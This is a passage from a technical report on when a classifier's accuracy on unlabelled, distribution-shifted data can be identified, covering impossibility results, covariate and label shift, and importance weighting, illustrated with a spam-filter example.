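# When can a classifier's accuracy be known without labels? Impossibility results and identifiability conditions

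## What is known and what is missing when a classifier meets unlabelled data?

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or brain scans into bleeding or no bleeding. The correct class of an input is its label, and the classifier's accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly. Anyone with a labelled sample can measure accuracy by comparing the classifier's answers with the labels. This isn't possible when the classifier is applied to unlabelled inputs from a new setting, such as another hospital, a later year or a different camera. Label-free accuracy estimation is the attempt to work out the accuracy on these new inputs from the inputs themselves and the old labelled data.

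*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers a fixed classifier f, labelled examples from a source distribution p_s(x, y), where x is the input and y the label, and unlabelled inputs from a target distribution p_t(x, y). An observer can learn p_t(x), how often each input occurs, but does not observe p_t(y|x), how often each label goes with a given input. The goal is to estimate f's target accuracy, the probability that f(x) = y for an example from the target. Improving f on the target is a separate problem, called domain adaptation.

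Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, work with a slightly more general quantity, the target risk, which is the average prediction loss over the target for any chosen loss function. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, target risk is one minus target accuracy. They treat f as a black box, and the problem does not require knowing how it works inside.

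### Why people want the number without labels

The obvious reason for missing labels is cost. Garg and colleagues call fresh target labels prohibitively expensive and slow to collect, especially if the target keeps changing. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which would need separate labelled sets for night, rain and odd traffic patterns. In radiology, checking an AI tool after purchase requires radiologists to annotate scans by hand, which *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes as laborious.

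Labels can also arrive late, even when there is money to pay for them. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation and recorded how long the true outcome took to become available. The lag was 24 to 72 hours for a model predicting transfer to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for a sepsis model, 7 to 30 days for an imaging-based risk model, and 2 to 8 weeks for a diagnostic aid. The models' performance declined during use, although nobody had changed them. The sepsis model's AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random patient who develops the condition above one who does not) fell from 0.80 at validation to 0.75 after the first six months of use. AUROC measures ranking, not accuracy, but the drop is a good reason not to assume that a validation figure still holds after deployment. In its *Request For Public Comment*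 (2025), the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, said that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device behaves in a changing clinic, and asked the public how to measure performance after deployment.

Some labels are never observed. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it approved the loan, and Ulichney and Coston discuss this problem as "selective labels". Other labels exist but stay private. For example, a hospital may publish its model but not the patient records it was trained on.

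A small number of target labels makes the problem much easier. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), for instance, uses a model to predict labels for the plentiful unlabelled inputs, then uses a few real labels to correct the resulting bias. The problem here is harder because there are no target labels.

### The usual estimators

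Most proposed methods belong to one of four families.

- Average confidence takes the probability that the classifier assigns to its own top answer, averages it over the target inputs, and treats the result as the accuracy.
- A confidence threshold, as in the Average Thresholded Confidence of Garg and colleagues, is a cut-off chosen so that the share of source examples above it equals the source accuracy; the estimate is then the share of target inputs above the same cut-off.
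- Disagreement methods run several models on the same target inputs and use the rate at which their answers differ as a guide to the rate of error.
- Regression on dataset statistics summarises how far a dataset has moved from the training data and fits a function from that summary to accuracy, an approach that *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) extends by training one evaluator across many models.

The regression approach also needs other shifted datasets that have labels, so that it can fit a relationship. Garg and colleagues object that such datasets may not exist before deployment, and that the fitted relationship may fail on a new kind of shift.

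Deng and colleagues judge a score by how strongly it correlates with true accuracy across many test sets, and they also study ranking several models on a single test set. A score can do well at both without being an estimate of accuracy. It might show that one dataset looks harder than another, for example, but this report is about stronger claims, such as that the classifier is right 77% of the time on a given dataset. None of these methods has access to p_t(y|x), however well it works in practice.

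### Where the problem came from

The name "unsupervised risk estimation" goes back to Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, credit them with first posing the problem formally. Donmez and colleagues acknowledged that it may seem surprising that risk can be estimated without labels. They assumed that the class frequencies p(y) are already known, as the frequency of a disease or of each letter in English text often is.

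Their simplest case shows how such an assumption makes it possible to calculate accuracy without labels. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and a classifier is right with the same probability θ on sick and healthy patients. The share of patients it flags must then be 0.1θ + 0.9(1 − θ), or 0.9 − 0.8θ. If it flags 26% of them, θ is 0.8, so its accuracy is 80%. The calculation uses no patient's diagnosis, but the 10% and the belief that the two error rates are equal both come from outside the unlabelled data. Donmez and colleagues warn that the estimate may mislead when the error rates differ, and may even be negative. The method also fails if exactly half the patients are sick, because a classifier with equal error rates then flags half of all patients whatever its accuracy.

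### A running example

A smaller version of the main problem, with source data included, shows what is missing. Let x and y each be 0 or 1, and let f(x) = x. For example, x = 1 could mean that an email contains a link and y = 1 that it is spam, so f is a crude filter that calls an email spam if it contains a link.

In the source, half of all emails are spam, so P(y=1) = 0.5. Links appear in 90% of spam (P(x=1|y=1) = 0.9) and 30% of ordinary email (P(x=1|y=0) = 0.3). Spam with links therefore makes up 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of all email, and ordinary email with links makes up 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which gives P(x=1) = 0.6. Spam makes up 0.45/0.6 = 75% of emails with links, and ordinary email makes up 0.35/0.4 = 87.5% of emails without them. The filter is right on spam with links (0.45 of all email) and ordinary email without links (0.35), so its source accuracy is 80%.

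Then the filter moves to a new mail server. There 84% of emails contain a link, and nobody has marked which ones are spam.

| Share of all emails | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Link, spam (filter right) | 0.45 | unknown |
| Link, ordinary (filter wrong) | 0.15 | unknown |
| No link, ordinary (filter right) | 0.35 | unknown |
| No link, spam (filter wrong) | 0.05 | unknown |
| All emails with a link | 0.60 | 0.84 |
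| All emails without a link | 0.40 | 0.16 |

For any classifier, target accuracy is an average over the target inputs of the chance of being right on each:

accuracy = Σₓ p_t(x) · p_t(y = f(x) | x)

(With continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral.) We can observe the first factor but not the second, which is the target labelling evaluated at the classifier's own answer. Steinhardt and Liang describe the target labelling as something "about which we have no observable information".

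In the example, let a be the share of spam among target emails with links, and b the share of ordinary emails among those without. The accuracy is then 0.84a + 0.16b. On the old server, a and b were 0.75 and 0.875, but the unlabelled data are not enough to tell whether these values hold on the new one. The extra links could come from more spam or from ordinary newsletters including links more often, and the filter would be much less accurate in the second case.

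### Estimation error and non-identifiability

An accuracy figure computed this way can be wrong for two quite different reasons.

The first is estimation error, which shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. The 84% comes from a sample, and its standard error, the typical size of the sampling mistake, is about 3.7 percentage points with 100 target emails, 0.37 with 10,000 and 0.04 with a million. The same applies to source quantities such as the 80%.

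The second reason is that a and b are unknown, and a million more unlabelled emails contain no more information about them than the first hundred did. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) traces the term "identification" to a 1949 article by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who proposed imagining that the probability distribution of the observations is fully known and then asking what would still be in doubt. Whatever remains in doubt is an identification problem. Manski writes that more data of the same kind cannot solve it, and that only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can help. Target labels would be a different kind of data.

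*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation for a related task, in which a classifier returns a set of plausible labels instead of one. It assumes unlimited source data and unlimited target inputs, so any impossibility that remains is not due to a small sample. This report makes the same assumption for label-free accuracy and, from here on, treats p_s(x, y) and p_t(x) as known exactly unless the text mentions sample size.

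The three definitions below are adapted from Lewbel's (2018) survey, *The Identification Zoo*. They all depend on what is observable, here p_s(x, y) and p_t(x), and on what one is willing to assume.

- Two target distributions are **observationally equivalent** if they give the same observable data. One mail server with a = 0.75 and another with a = 0.5 are equivalent in this sense so long as 84% of the emails on each have links.
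- The **identified set** is the collection of all accuracy values that fit both the observable distributions and the assumptions.
- The accuracy is **identifiable** if that set has exactly one member, whatever the true target turns out to be among those the assumptions allow.

Suppose we knew that a = 0.75 on the new server, but knew only that b was between 0.5 and 1. The accuracy would then lie between 0.63 + 0.08 = 71% and 0.63 + 0.16 = 79%. This interval is called the identified set. Unlike a confidence interval, it would not shrink as we collected more unlabelled emails, but learning more about b would shrink it.

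Lewbel stresses that identification comes before estimation. If a quantity is not identifiable, it has no consistent estimator, meaning one that is sure to converge to the true value as the data grow. So any proof that a method converges to the target accuracy must contain an assumption about the target, and it is worth finding. Error bars computed by resampling the data cover only estimation error. With a large enough sample, they will be very narrow, even though the accuracy estimate may be far off.

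### The assumptions people usually make

Two assumptions dominate the literature, and each holds one part of the source distribution fixed. Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Under **label shift**, the class frequencies change while p(x|y) stays the same. If both p(y|x) and p(x|y) may change, the shift is a **joint shift**. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) illustrates joint shift with a company that predicts which customers will leave and finds two years later that departures have risen in some states and fallen in others.

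For the spam filter, covariate shift means that an email with a link is still spam 75% of the time, and an email without one is still ordinary 87.5% of the time. Label shift means that spammers still put links in 90% of their emails and everyone else in 30%, but the proportion of spam can change. Either could be true of a real mail server. Ulichney and Coston, who assume covariate shift for their own estimator, say that this assumption cannot be tested directly with observable data.

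## Why can no method work without assumptions?

The new mail server could be one of two versions, each with links in 84% of its emails. In the first, every email with a link is spam and every email without one is ordinary. In the second, the reverse is true. The link filter is right about every email in the first version and wrong about every email in the second. Without labels, the two versions look the same, and the labelled data from the old server are also the same in both cases.

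For any classifier f, two targets can share the same input distribution p_t(x) but have different labels. In one, y = f(x) for every input, and in the other, every label differs from f(x). The two targets are observationally equivalent, but f's accuracy is 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Mixing them gives every accuracy in between, so the identified set without assumptions runs from 0 to 100%.

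### How large the error must be

Let Â be any estimate of the accuracy, computed in any way from the observable data. Since those data have the same distribution on both targets, so does Â. Any number's distance from 1 and its distance from 0 add up to at least 1, and this remains true on average:

E|Â − 1| + E|Â − 0| ≥ 1

The first term is the expected absolute error on the all-right target, and the second is the same error on the all-wrong target. They can't both be below one half, so on at least one target the estimator is off by 50 percentage points or more on average. Randomising doesn't help, because the estimator's random draws also have the same distribution on both targets. The bound is tight, because always answering "50%" without looking at any data achieves it.

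The argument doesn't depend on sample size, so the bound holds even with unlimited data. It also holds with access to the classifier's internals. The classifier's confidence scores, internal activations and rate of disagreement with other models depend only on the inputs, the source data and the models, which are the same for both targets.

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) uses the same two-case argument for calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. Its theorem covers every signal computed from the model without true labels, and in its strongest form it also puts the worst-case error at one half. That figure is somewhat too high for most classifiers, because it requires a possible gap of 100 points, which occurs only at extreme confidences, such as when a classifier is fully confident and never right. If a classifier reports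 90% confidence on everything, its accuracy could be 90% (no gap) or 0% (a gap of 90 points), so the argument gives a worst-case error of 45 points.

Wang concludes that a language model grading another model's answers without an answer key can't measure that model's calibration in the worst case, however capable the grader is. But the proof treats every labelling as possible, which isn't true when the grader can work out the answer itself. Arithmetic allows only one answer to 17 × 23, so a grader that can calculate it is in effect supplying the label. It can't work out in the same way whether a particular borrower will repay.

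### The same result without any drift in the inputs

On the new mail server, the share of emails with links rose from 60% to 84%, which was at least a sign that something had changed. Suppose instead that it had stayed at 60%, while the share of spam among emails with links fell to 25% and the share of ordinary email among those without links fell to 12.5%. The filter's accuracy would drop from 80% to 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 20%. Chen and colleagues likewise point out that when the input distributions are identical, an estimator that sees only inputs should report no change in performance, yet the true change can be anything.

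Many organisations run drift detectors, programs that compare incoming inputs (or the classifier's scores on them) with a reference sample and raise an alarm when the two differ. If only p(y|x) has changed, any alarm is false. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this case in two application domains, and all of its monitoring metrics stayed exactly the same in every time window. This result checks the algebra more than it adds new evidence, since a function of the inputs can't change when the inputs don't.

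*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) also concludes that, in data streams, a detector without labels can only find drift that affects the inputs. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), such detectors rely on the inputs and the labelling often changing together. That may be reasonable for a given application, but it is still an assumption about the shift.

A related problem exists even when the distribution doesn't shift. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) considers an evaluator whose labelled test examples come from the right distribution but may have been in the model's training data. The model could have memorised those answers and be wrong everywhere else. The paper proves that if the evaluator sees only the model's outputs on those examples, accurate evaluation is possible only when a fairly small number of distinct inputs carry nearly all the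 probability. A transit company's chatbot might come close to this, since so many users ask what a monthly pass costs. Without a shift, a label the evaluator has seen at least stays correct for that input. Under an unrestricted shift, identical emails can have one label on the old server and another on the new one.

### How much must an assumption pin down?

In practice, people make assumptions. Let 𝒫 be the set of target labellings p_t(y|x) consistent with those assumptions, p_s(x, y) and p_t(x). By Proposition 1 of Garg and colleagues, the accuracy of every classifier is identifiable if and only if 𝒫 has exactly one member.

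One direction is immediate, because if only one labelling is possible, we can substitute it into the accuracy formula and compute the accuracy of any classifier f.

For the other direction, take two classes, 0 and 1, and suppose that 𝒫 contains two labellings, p and p′, which differ on inputs that occur with positive probability in the target. Garg and colleagues then build a classifier that exposes the difference. Wherever p gives class 1 a higher probability than p′ does, the classifier predicts 0. Wherever p gives class 1 a lower probability, it predicts 1. On every input where the labellings differ, this classifier is therefore less likely to be right under p than under p′, and the shortfalls add up:

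accuracy under p′ − accuracy under p = Σₓ p_t(x) · |p(1|x) − p′(1|x)| > 0

The observable data are the same under both labellings, so this classifier's accuracy is not identifiable.

For the mail server, suppose that some assumption had ruled out every labelling except two.

| | Labelling p | Labelling p′ |
|---|---|---|
| Spam among emails with links | 90% | 82% |
| Ordinary among emails without links | 55% | 97% |
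| Accuracy of the link filter | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Accuracy of a filter that never flags anything | 17.2% | 30.6% |

Labelling p makes spam more likely than the other labelling does, both among emails with links (90% against 82%) and among emails without them (45% against 3%). The proof's recipe therefore predicts "ordinary" for both kinds of email, which gives the filter in the last row. The filter's accuracy depends on which labelling is true, and the unlabelled emails don't show which one is.

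Garg and colleagues summarize the proposition as saying that identifying accuracy is as hard as identifying the optimal predictor, a task for which learning theory already has impossibility theorems. The optimal predictor chooses the most probable label for each input, so anyone who knows p_t(y|x) also knows the optimal predictor. Scoring every classifier can be strictly harder than finding the best one, because knowing the optimal predictor does not always determine p_t(y|x). In the table, the link filter is the best possible predictor under both labellings, since most emails with links are spam and most without are ordinary, but knowing this would not let us score the filter that never flags anything.

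As a corollary, they show that if two kinds of shift fit the same data but imply different accuracies, a method that is right about one must be wrong about the other. They give an example with two Gaussian classes in which covariate shift and label shift conflict in this way. A method said to work for any shift therefore relies on an unstated assumption.

### What changes for a single classifier

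The proposition depends heavily on the words "every classifier". Knowing the accuracy of one particular classifier requires only one number, the average probability that the label agrees with its answer, and different labellings can give the same number. In the table, the link filter's accuracy is 84.4% under both labellings, so someone who could rule out every other labelling would know its accuracy without knowing which of the two is true.

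The simplest case is a constant classifier, such as a test that declares everyone healthy. Its accuracy equals the share of people who are healthy. If a disease registry gives that share, we know the test's accuracy without knowing how the disease relates to symptoms or scans.

For less trivial classifiers, knowing the class frequency helps but usually isn't enough. Suppose the provider knows that 80% of the email on the new server is spam. Let a again be the share of spam among emails with links, and b the share of ordinary emails among those without. Then 0.84a + 0.16(1 − b) = 0.8, so the link filter's accuracy, 0.84a + 0.16b, equals 0.64 + 0.32b. Since b can be anything from 0 to 1, the accuracy can be anywhere from 64% to 96%, which is still a wide range, though much narrower than 0 to 100%.

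One can also make an assumption about the classifier itself. If f is calibrated on the target, so that predictions made with confidence c are right a fraction c of the time, its accuracy equals its average confidence there. This assumption restricts p_t(y|x) only in how the labels relate to f's confidence. But Garg and colleagues point out that deep networks calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on a new distribution. Checking whether f is calibrated on the target would require target labels.

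We can therefore assume less if we consider only one classifier, but we still have to assume something. The argument with the two mail servers used a single fixed f, and it applies even to the constant classifier if the class frequency is unknown.

### Prediction sets and the price of hedging

A classifier that may return several labels at once can make fewer errors by returning more labels. Han and colleagues study such prediction sets and require that, for each class c, the set contain c for at least, say, 90% of the inputs whose true label is c. A rule that always returns every label meets this requirement on any target but is useless, so the question is how large the sets have to be.

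Their Proposition 2 compares two targets with the same inputs. In terms of the mail server, on both targets 84% of emails have links, 14% are ordinary emails without links, and 2% are spam without links. The only difference is that the emails with links are all ordinary on one target (perhaps a wave of newsletters) and all spam on the other.

On the newsletter target, emails with links make up 0.84/0.98, or about 86%, of ordinary email. To cover 90% of ordinary email there, a rule must include "ordinary" in its set for at least 88% of emails with links, even if it covers every ordinary email without a link. A label-free rule can't distinguish the two targets, so it includes "ordinary" just as often for emails with links on the spam target, where none of those inclusions are needed. This adds an average of at least 0.84 × 0.883, or about 0.74, extra labels per email in a problem with only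 two labels.

In general, let m be the share of inputs in the disputed region, let θ be the share of the class that falls in that region on the target where the whole region belongs to the class, and let α be the permitted miss rate. A label-free rule that covers every class on both targets must then return sets that are, on average, larger than the best rule's on the other target by at least

β = m(θ − α)/θ

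whenever θ is larger than α. Randomised rules face the same cost. In a simulation of such paired targets, all 180 pairs of label-free outputs were identical, and the cost came within 0.0058 of the formula.

For a single accuracy figure, the comparable hedge is to report "between 0 and 100%", which is always correct but uninformative. The proposition concerns unrestricted joint shift, and Han and colleagues state explicitly that it does not rule out label-free guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or another assumption linking source and target. They also calculate how many target labels would fill the gap.

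### Are these cases contrived?

The figure of 50 points assumes that a spam filter can be wrong about every email, which is unrealistic, but the argument works for any two equivalent targets. If their accuracies differ by d, every estimator has an expected error of at least d/2 on one of them. For example, suppose that 90% of emails without links are ordinary, and that spam makes up 80% of emails with links on one server and 60% on the other. Both servers are plausible. The filter's accuracy is 81.6% on the first and 64.8% on the second, so any estimator has an expected error of at least 8.4 points on one of them. Wang proves a similar graded version for calibration error.

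How often the labelling changes in practice seems to depend on the kind of data. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang et al., 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in p(y|x) were the most common kind. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu et al., 2024) attributes such changes to missing variables. For example, a table might record a person's age, schooling and occupation but not the local cost of living. Two people in different US states with identical rows could then have quite different chances of earning over $50,000.

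Zeng and colleagues trained models on data from one state and tested them on another, for 7,650 pairs across three prediction tasks. In the task of predicting public health insurance coverage, adjusting a model on 32 labelled examples from the new state improved it by an average of 1.2 percentage points over all 2,550 pairs, and 5.4 points over the 500 worst. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the view that the source labels lacked information that mattered in the new state.

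The objection is stronger for images. Zeng and colleagues note that people label pictures consistently, so shifts between image datasets mostly change the inputs. For example, a dog photographed at night is still labelled a dog. But action recognition, also a visual task, gives some reason for caution. Han and colleagues calibrated prediction sets for 90% coverage on one collection of recorded human movements and applied them to another recorded with different sensors. Coverage fell to about 50%, and to essentially zero for the worst class. They warn that this result doesn't establish which kind of shift caused the failure, so it can't be counted as a case of changed labelling. It does show that source calibration can fail badly on data that wasn't constructed to make it fail.

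### Replacing the worst case with a prior

A method can also be judged by its average performance over the situations it is likely to meet, instead of by its worst case. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) takes this approach to learning a classifier for the target. It starts from a prior π, which is a probability distribution over situations. Each situation consists of a source input distribution, a target input distribution and a true labelling rule that holds in both, so the paper already assumes covariate shift. The learner knows π and sees labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs. Its score is its average error on the target over situations drawn from π, so rare, hard cases count for little.

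This problem has an exact solution. Bayes' rule combines π with the observed data to give a posterior distribution over labelling rules, and so a posterior probability ρ(y|x) for each label y at each target input x. The best learner predicts the most probable label for each input, and its error is one minus the average of the highest ρ(y|x) over the target inputs.

The posterior target label uncertainty, U, measures how hard a situation is. It is the average entropy of ρ(·|x) over the target inputs. Entropy is zero when one label is certain and greatest when all labels are equally likely. With two classes, every learner's error given the observed data is at least U²/4 + e*², where e* is the error of the best learner. U depends on π, and when the posterior is uncertain, every learner makes mistakes.

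One example shows how a prior lets a learner infer target labels from source labels. The source inputs lie on the bottom-right quarter of a circle. Under the prior, a straight line through the centre separates the two classes, with every angle equally likely. If the target inputs lie on the top-left quarter, the best learner makes no errors, because a line through the centre always gives opposite points opposite labels. If they lie on the top-right quarter, its average error is 12.5%.

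None of these target inputs occurs in the source. The source labels are informative about them only because the prior allows nothing but straight lines through the centre. If the prior instead made each target input's label an independent fair coin toss, the same source data would carry no information about the target labels. Every ρ(y|x) and the best learner's error would then be one half.

In another of their examples, the prior ties the class boundary to the location of the target inputs. A learner can then find the boundary from the unlabelled target inputs and use the source labels to tell which class lies on each side, so the best learner's error is zero. Unlabelled inputs can thus be very informative about labels, provided the prior connects the two.

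The posterior also gives a label-free estimate of a fixed classifier f's accuracy, which is the average of ρ(f(x)|x) over target inputs. Suppose two analysts both know that 84% of emails on the new server have links. One believes that spammers sent the extra links, and expects a and b to be about 0.9 each. The other suspects newsletters, and expects a to be about 0.5 and b about 0.9. Their estimates of the filter's accuracy are 90% and 56%. Another million unlabelled emails would not settle the disagreement, because they would only show what share of emails have links, which both analysts already know.

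*Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) explains that when a parameter is only partially identified, more data concentrate the posterior around the identified set, but its shape within that set depends on the prior even in the limit. In ordinary problems, the prior's influence eventually disappears as data accumulate. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a prior can make a parameter identified in the Bayesian sense even when it is not identified in the usual sense. These results are consistent because a prior can be as restrictive as one likes. For instance, a prior that puts all its weight on p_t(y|x) = p_s(y|x) is equivalent to the covariate shift assumption.

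Dong and colleagues say that the most important step for practitioners is to choose a π that reflects what they know about how the source, the target and the labelling are linked, and acknowledge that a precise π is often lacking. A mail provider with labelled records from fifty earlier servers could estimate π from them. It would still have to assume that the fifty-first server resembles the others in how links relate to spam, and it couldn't confirm this from the unlabelled emails on that server.

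## What must hold for accuracy to be identifiable under covariate shift?

Under covariate shift, the unseen p_t(y|x) in the accuracy formula equals the known p_s(y|x). The old mail server's 75% and 87.5% therefore also hold on the new one, so the link filter's accuracy there is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%, three points below its source accuracy.

This calculation uses the filter's accuracy on each kind of input. That's easy with two kinds of email, but most real inputs occur only once in a dataset. Importance weighting works with individual source examples instead. Write 1[f(x) ≠ y] for the error indicator, which is 1 when f is wrong and 0 when it is right. The target error is

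error = Σ p_t(x, y) · 1[f(x) ≠ y]

where the sum runs over all pairs of input and label. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_s(x, y) turns this into an average over the source:

error = Σ p_s(x, y) · [p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y)] · 1[f(x) ≠ y]

The ratio still contains the unknown target labelling. But p_t(x, y) is p_t(x) · p_t(y|x), and p_s(x, y) is p_s(x) · p_s(y|x). Under covariate shift the two labelling factors are equal and cancel, which leaves the formula that Garg and colleagues use for this case:

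error = E_s[ w(x) · 1[f(x) ≠ y] ], with w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x)

Here E_s is the average over the source, and w(x) is the importance weight. Emails with links have weight 0.84/0.60 = 1.4, and emails without links have weight 0.16/0.40 = 0.4. On the source, the filter's mistakes were ordinary emails with links (0.15 of all email) and spam without links (0.05). Its target error is 1.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 23%, which agrees with the 77% accuracy.

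The derivation needs two conditions. First, the labelling must be the same in source and target for every input that occurs in the target, or the factors don't cancel. Second, p_s(x) must be above zero wherever p_t(x) is, a condition called overlap, or the ratio p_t(x)/p_s(x) is undefined. Together, these conditions leave only one possible target labelling, so the accuracy of every classifier is identifiable.

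The same weights give other measures of performance. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) develops estimators of the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the area under the curve for an unlabelled population under covariate shift. These measures can change much more than accuracy. The link filter flags 30% of ordinary email on the old server, but 0.21/(0.21 + 0.14) = 60% on the new one. Its accuracy falls by only three points because ordinary email is a smaller share of all email on the new server.

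### Inputs the source never contained

Suppose 20% of the email on the new server contains a QR code, which no email on the old server did, and the other 80% has the mix of links described above. The filter is right on 77% of that 80%, or 61.6% of all email. It could be right about none of the QR-code emails or all of them, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 61.6% to 81.6%. The width of this interval always equals the share of target inputs that cannot occur in the source.

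Importance weighting doesn't reveal the problem here unless someone checks for it. The source has no examples of the QR-code emails, so the weighted mistakes add up to 18.4% and the weighted correct answers to 61.6%. An analyst who subtracts the error from 100% reports 81.6%, the top of the interval, while one who weights the correct answers reports 61.6%, the bottom. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights, which gives 77% by either method and hides the disagreement. It is better to check the average raw weight in the source first, since it should be 1 and is 0.8 here.

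*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes missing overlap as typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning. An analyst can still get a single accuracy estimate by assuming, for example, that QR-code emails are spam as often as emails with links are, but the old server has no data to check this further assumption about the target.

### When the inputs leave out something that matters

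The labelling can also change when nothing about spam has changed. Let v be a variable that affects the label but is not part of x, such as whether the recipient knows the sender. Then

p_t(y|x) = Σᵥ p_t(y|x, v) · p_t(v|x)

Even if the first factor is the same everywhere, p(y|x) changes when the mix of senders does. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) gives a short proof of this for diagnostic models. If p(y|v) and p(x|y, v) stay fixed, where y is the disease and x is the scan, then p(y|x, v) stays fixed too, but p(y|x) generally changes when the frequency of v does.

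Suppose that on the old server, strangers sent three quarters of the emails with links, and 95% of those were spam, against 15% of those from known senders. Overall, 75% of emails with links were then spam. If strangers send only half of the emails with links on the new server, that share drops to 55%, and the filter's accuracy is 0.84 × 0.55 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 60.2%. Weighting by links alone still gives an estimate of 77%.

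If both servers record whether the recipient knows the sender, we can weight by link and sender together and recover the 60.2%. The filter doesn't have to use the sender for this to work, so it makes sense to log variables for evaluation even when the classifier ignores them.

An observed change in the inputs is often a reason to suspect an omitted variable. *When Shift Happens* (2025) considers an unobserved variable that influences both inputs and labels, and notes that a change in its distribution can change the inputs, the class frequencies and p(y|x) all at once. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), which is about carrying effect estimates over to new populations, also reports that covariate shift does not fully explain the total shift, but that the observed shift in the inputs can help predict the unobserved shift in p(y|x). That would help bound the accuracy, but not determine it exactly.

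Reweighting can also do harm. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes two learning tasks with indistinguishable training data, where reweighting greatly helps in one and does serious damage in the other.

### How many labelled examples the weights use up

From here on, suppose that both conditions hold. Unlimited data would then reveal the accuracy, but real samples may be far too small.

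Some source examples count for more than others, which makes the estimate noisier. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give the standard variance formula. For a sample of n source examples and a classifier with target error e, it becomes

variance = (1/n) · ( E_t[ w(x) · 1[f(x) ≠ y] ] − e² )

On the mail server, the first term in the brackets is 0.21 × 1.4 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.302, and e² is 0.053. With 1,000 labelled source emails, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. It would be 1.3 points with 1,000 labelled target emails, so a shift this mild increases the standard error only slightly.

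A rougher summary is the effective sample size, which is n divided by the average squared weight in the source. The average squared weight is 0.6 × 1.4² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 1.24, so 1,000 emails give an effective sample size of about 806. Also weighting by sender, as the omitted variable required, raises the average to 1.63 and reduces the effective sample size to about 613. Adding variables to x tends to make an unchanged p(y|x) more believable, but it also makes the weights more uneven and overlap harder to satisfy.

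This gets much worse as variables accumulate. The average squared weight is one plus the chi-squared divergence between target and source, and *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews results that guarantee accuracy once the sample is much larger than this number. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the guarantee often asks for too much. In many cases the sample size that is both necessary and sufficient is roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight over the target. Their binomial example fits a mail filter that looks at many independent yes-or-no features, each of which moves from 60% to 84% as links did:

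| Number of features | Average squared weight | exp(D) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 74 | 15 |
| 50 | 47,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 2.2 billion | 810,000 |

The theorem determines the last column only to within a factor of roughly 100 either way for 100 features, but the growth is exponential under both criteria. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the two columns differ because squaring lets a few very large weights dominate, while the logarithm dampens them. It also gives a case in which the variance is infinite but D is finite.

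The theorem's condition is necessary only in the worst case. For example, if a filter's accuracy depended only on whether an email had a link, we could ignore the other 99 features and weight emails only by whether they had one.

Below the threshold, the average weight in the sample is likely to fall well short of 1, just as it does when overlap fails. The usual error bars may not reveal this, and Chatterjee and Diaconis call a variance computed from the sample inherently unreliable as a test of convergence. Suppose one kind of email makes up 0.01% of emails on the old server and 10% on the new one. Its weight is 1,000, but a sample of 1,000 old emails has a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, all the weights in the sample are about 0.9, and the estimate looks stable even though it leaves out a tenth of the target.

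One remedy is to pull the weights toward 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) raises them to powers between 0 and 1 and averages the resulting models. It does this to fit a predictor, but scoring one involves the same trade-off between noise and bias. For the filter, a power of 0 gives the source accuracy, 80%, and a power of 1 gives 77%. A power of one half, with the weights rescaled to average 1, gives 78.3%, which is less noisy than the 77% estimate but biased toward the source accuracy.

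### Learning the weights from data

So far we have assumed that the weights are known. In practice we have to estimate them from two samples of inputs, and dividing one estimated density by another does this poorly. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) notes that errors grow where the source density is close to zero, which is also where the weights matter most.

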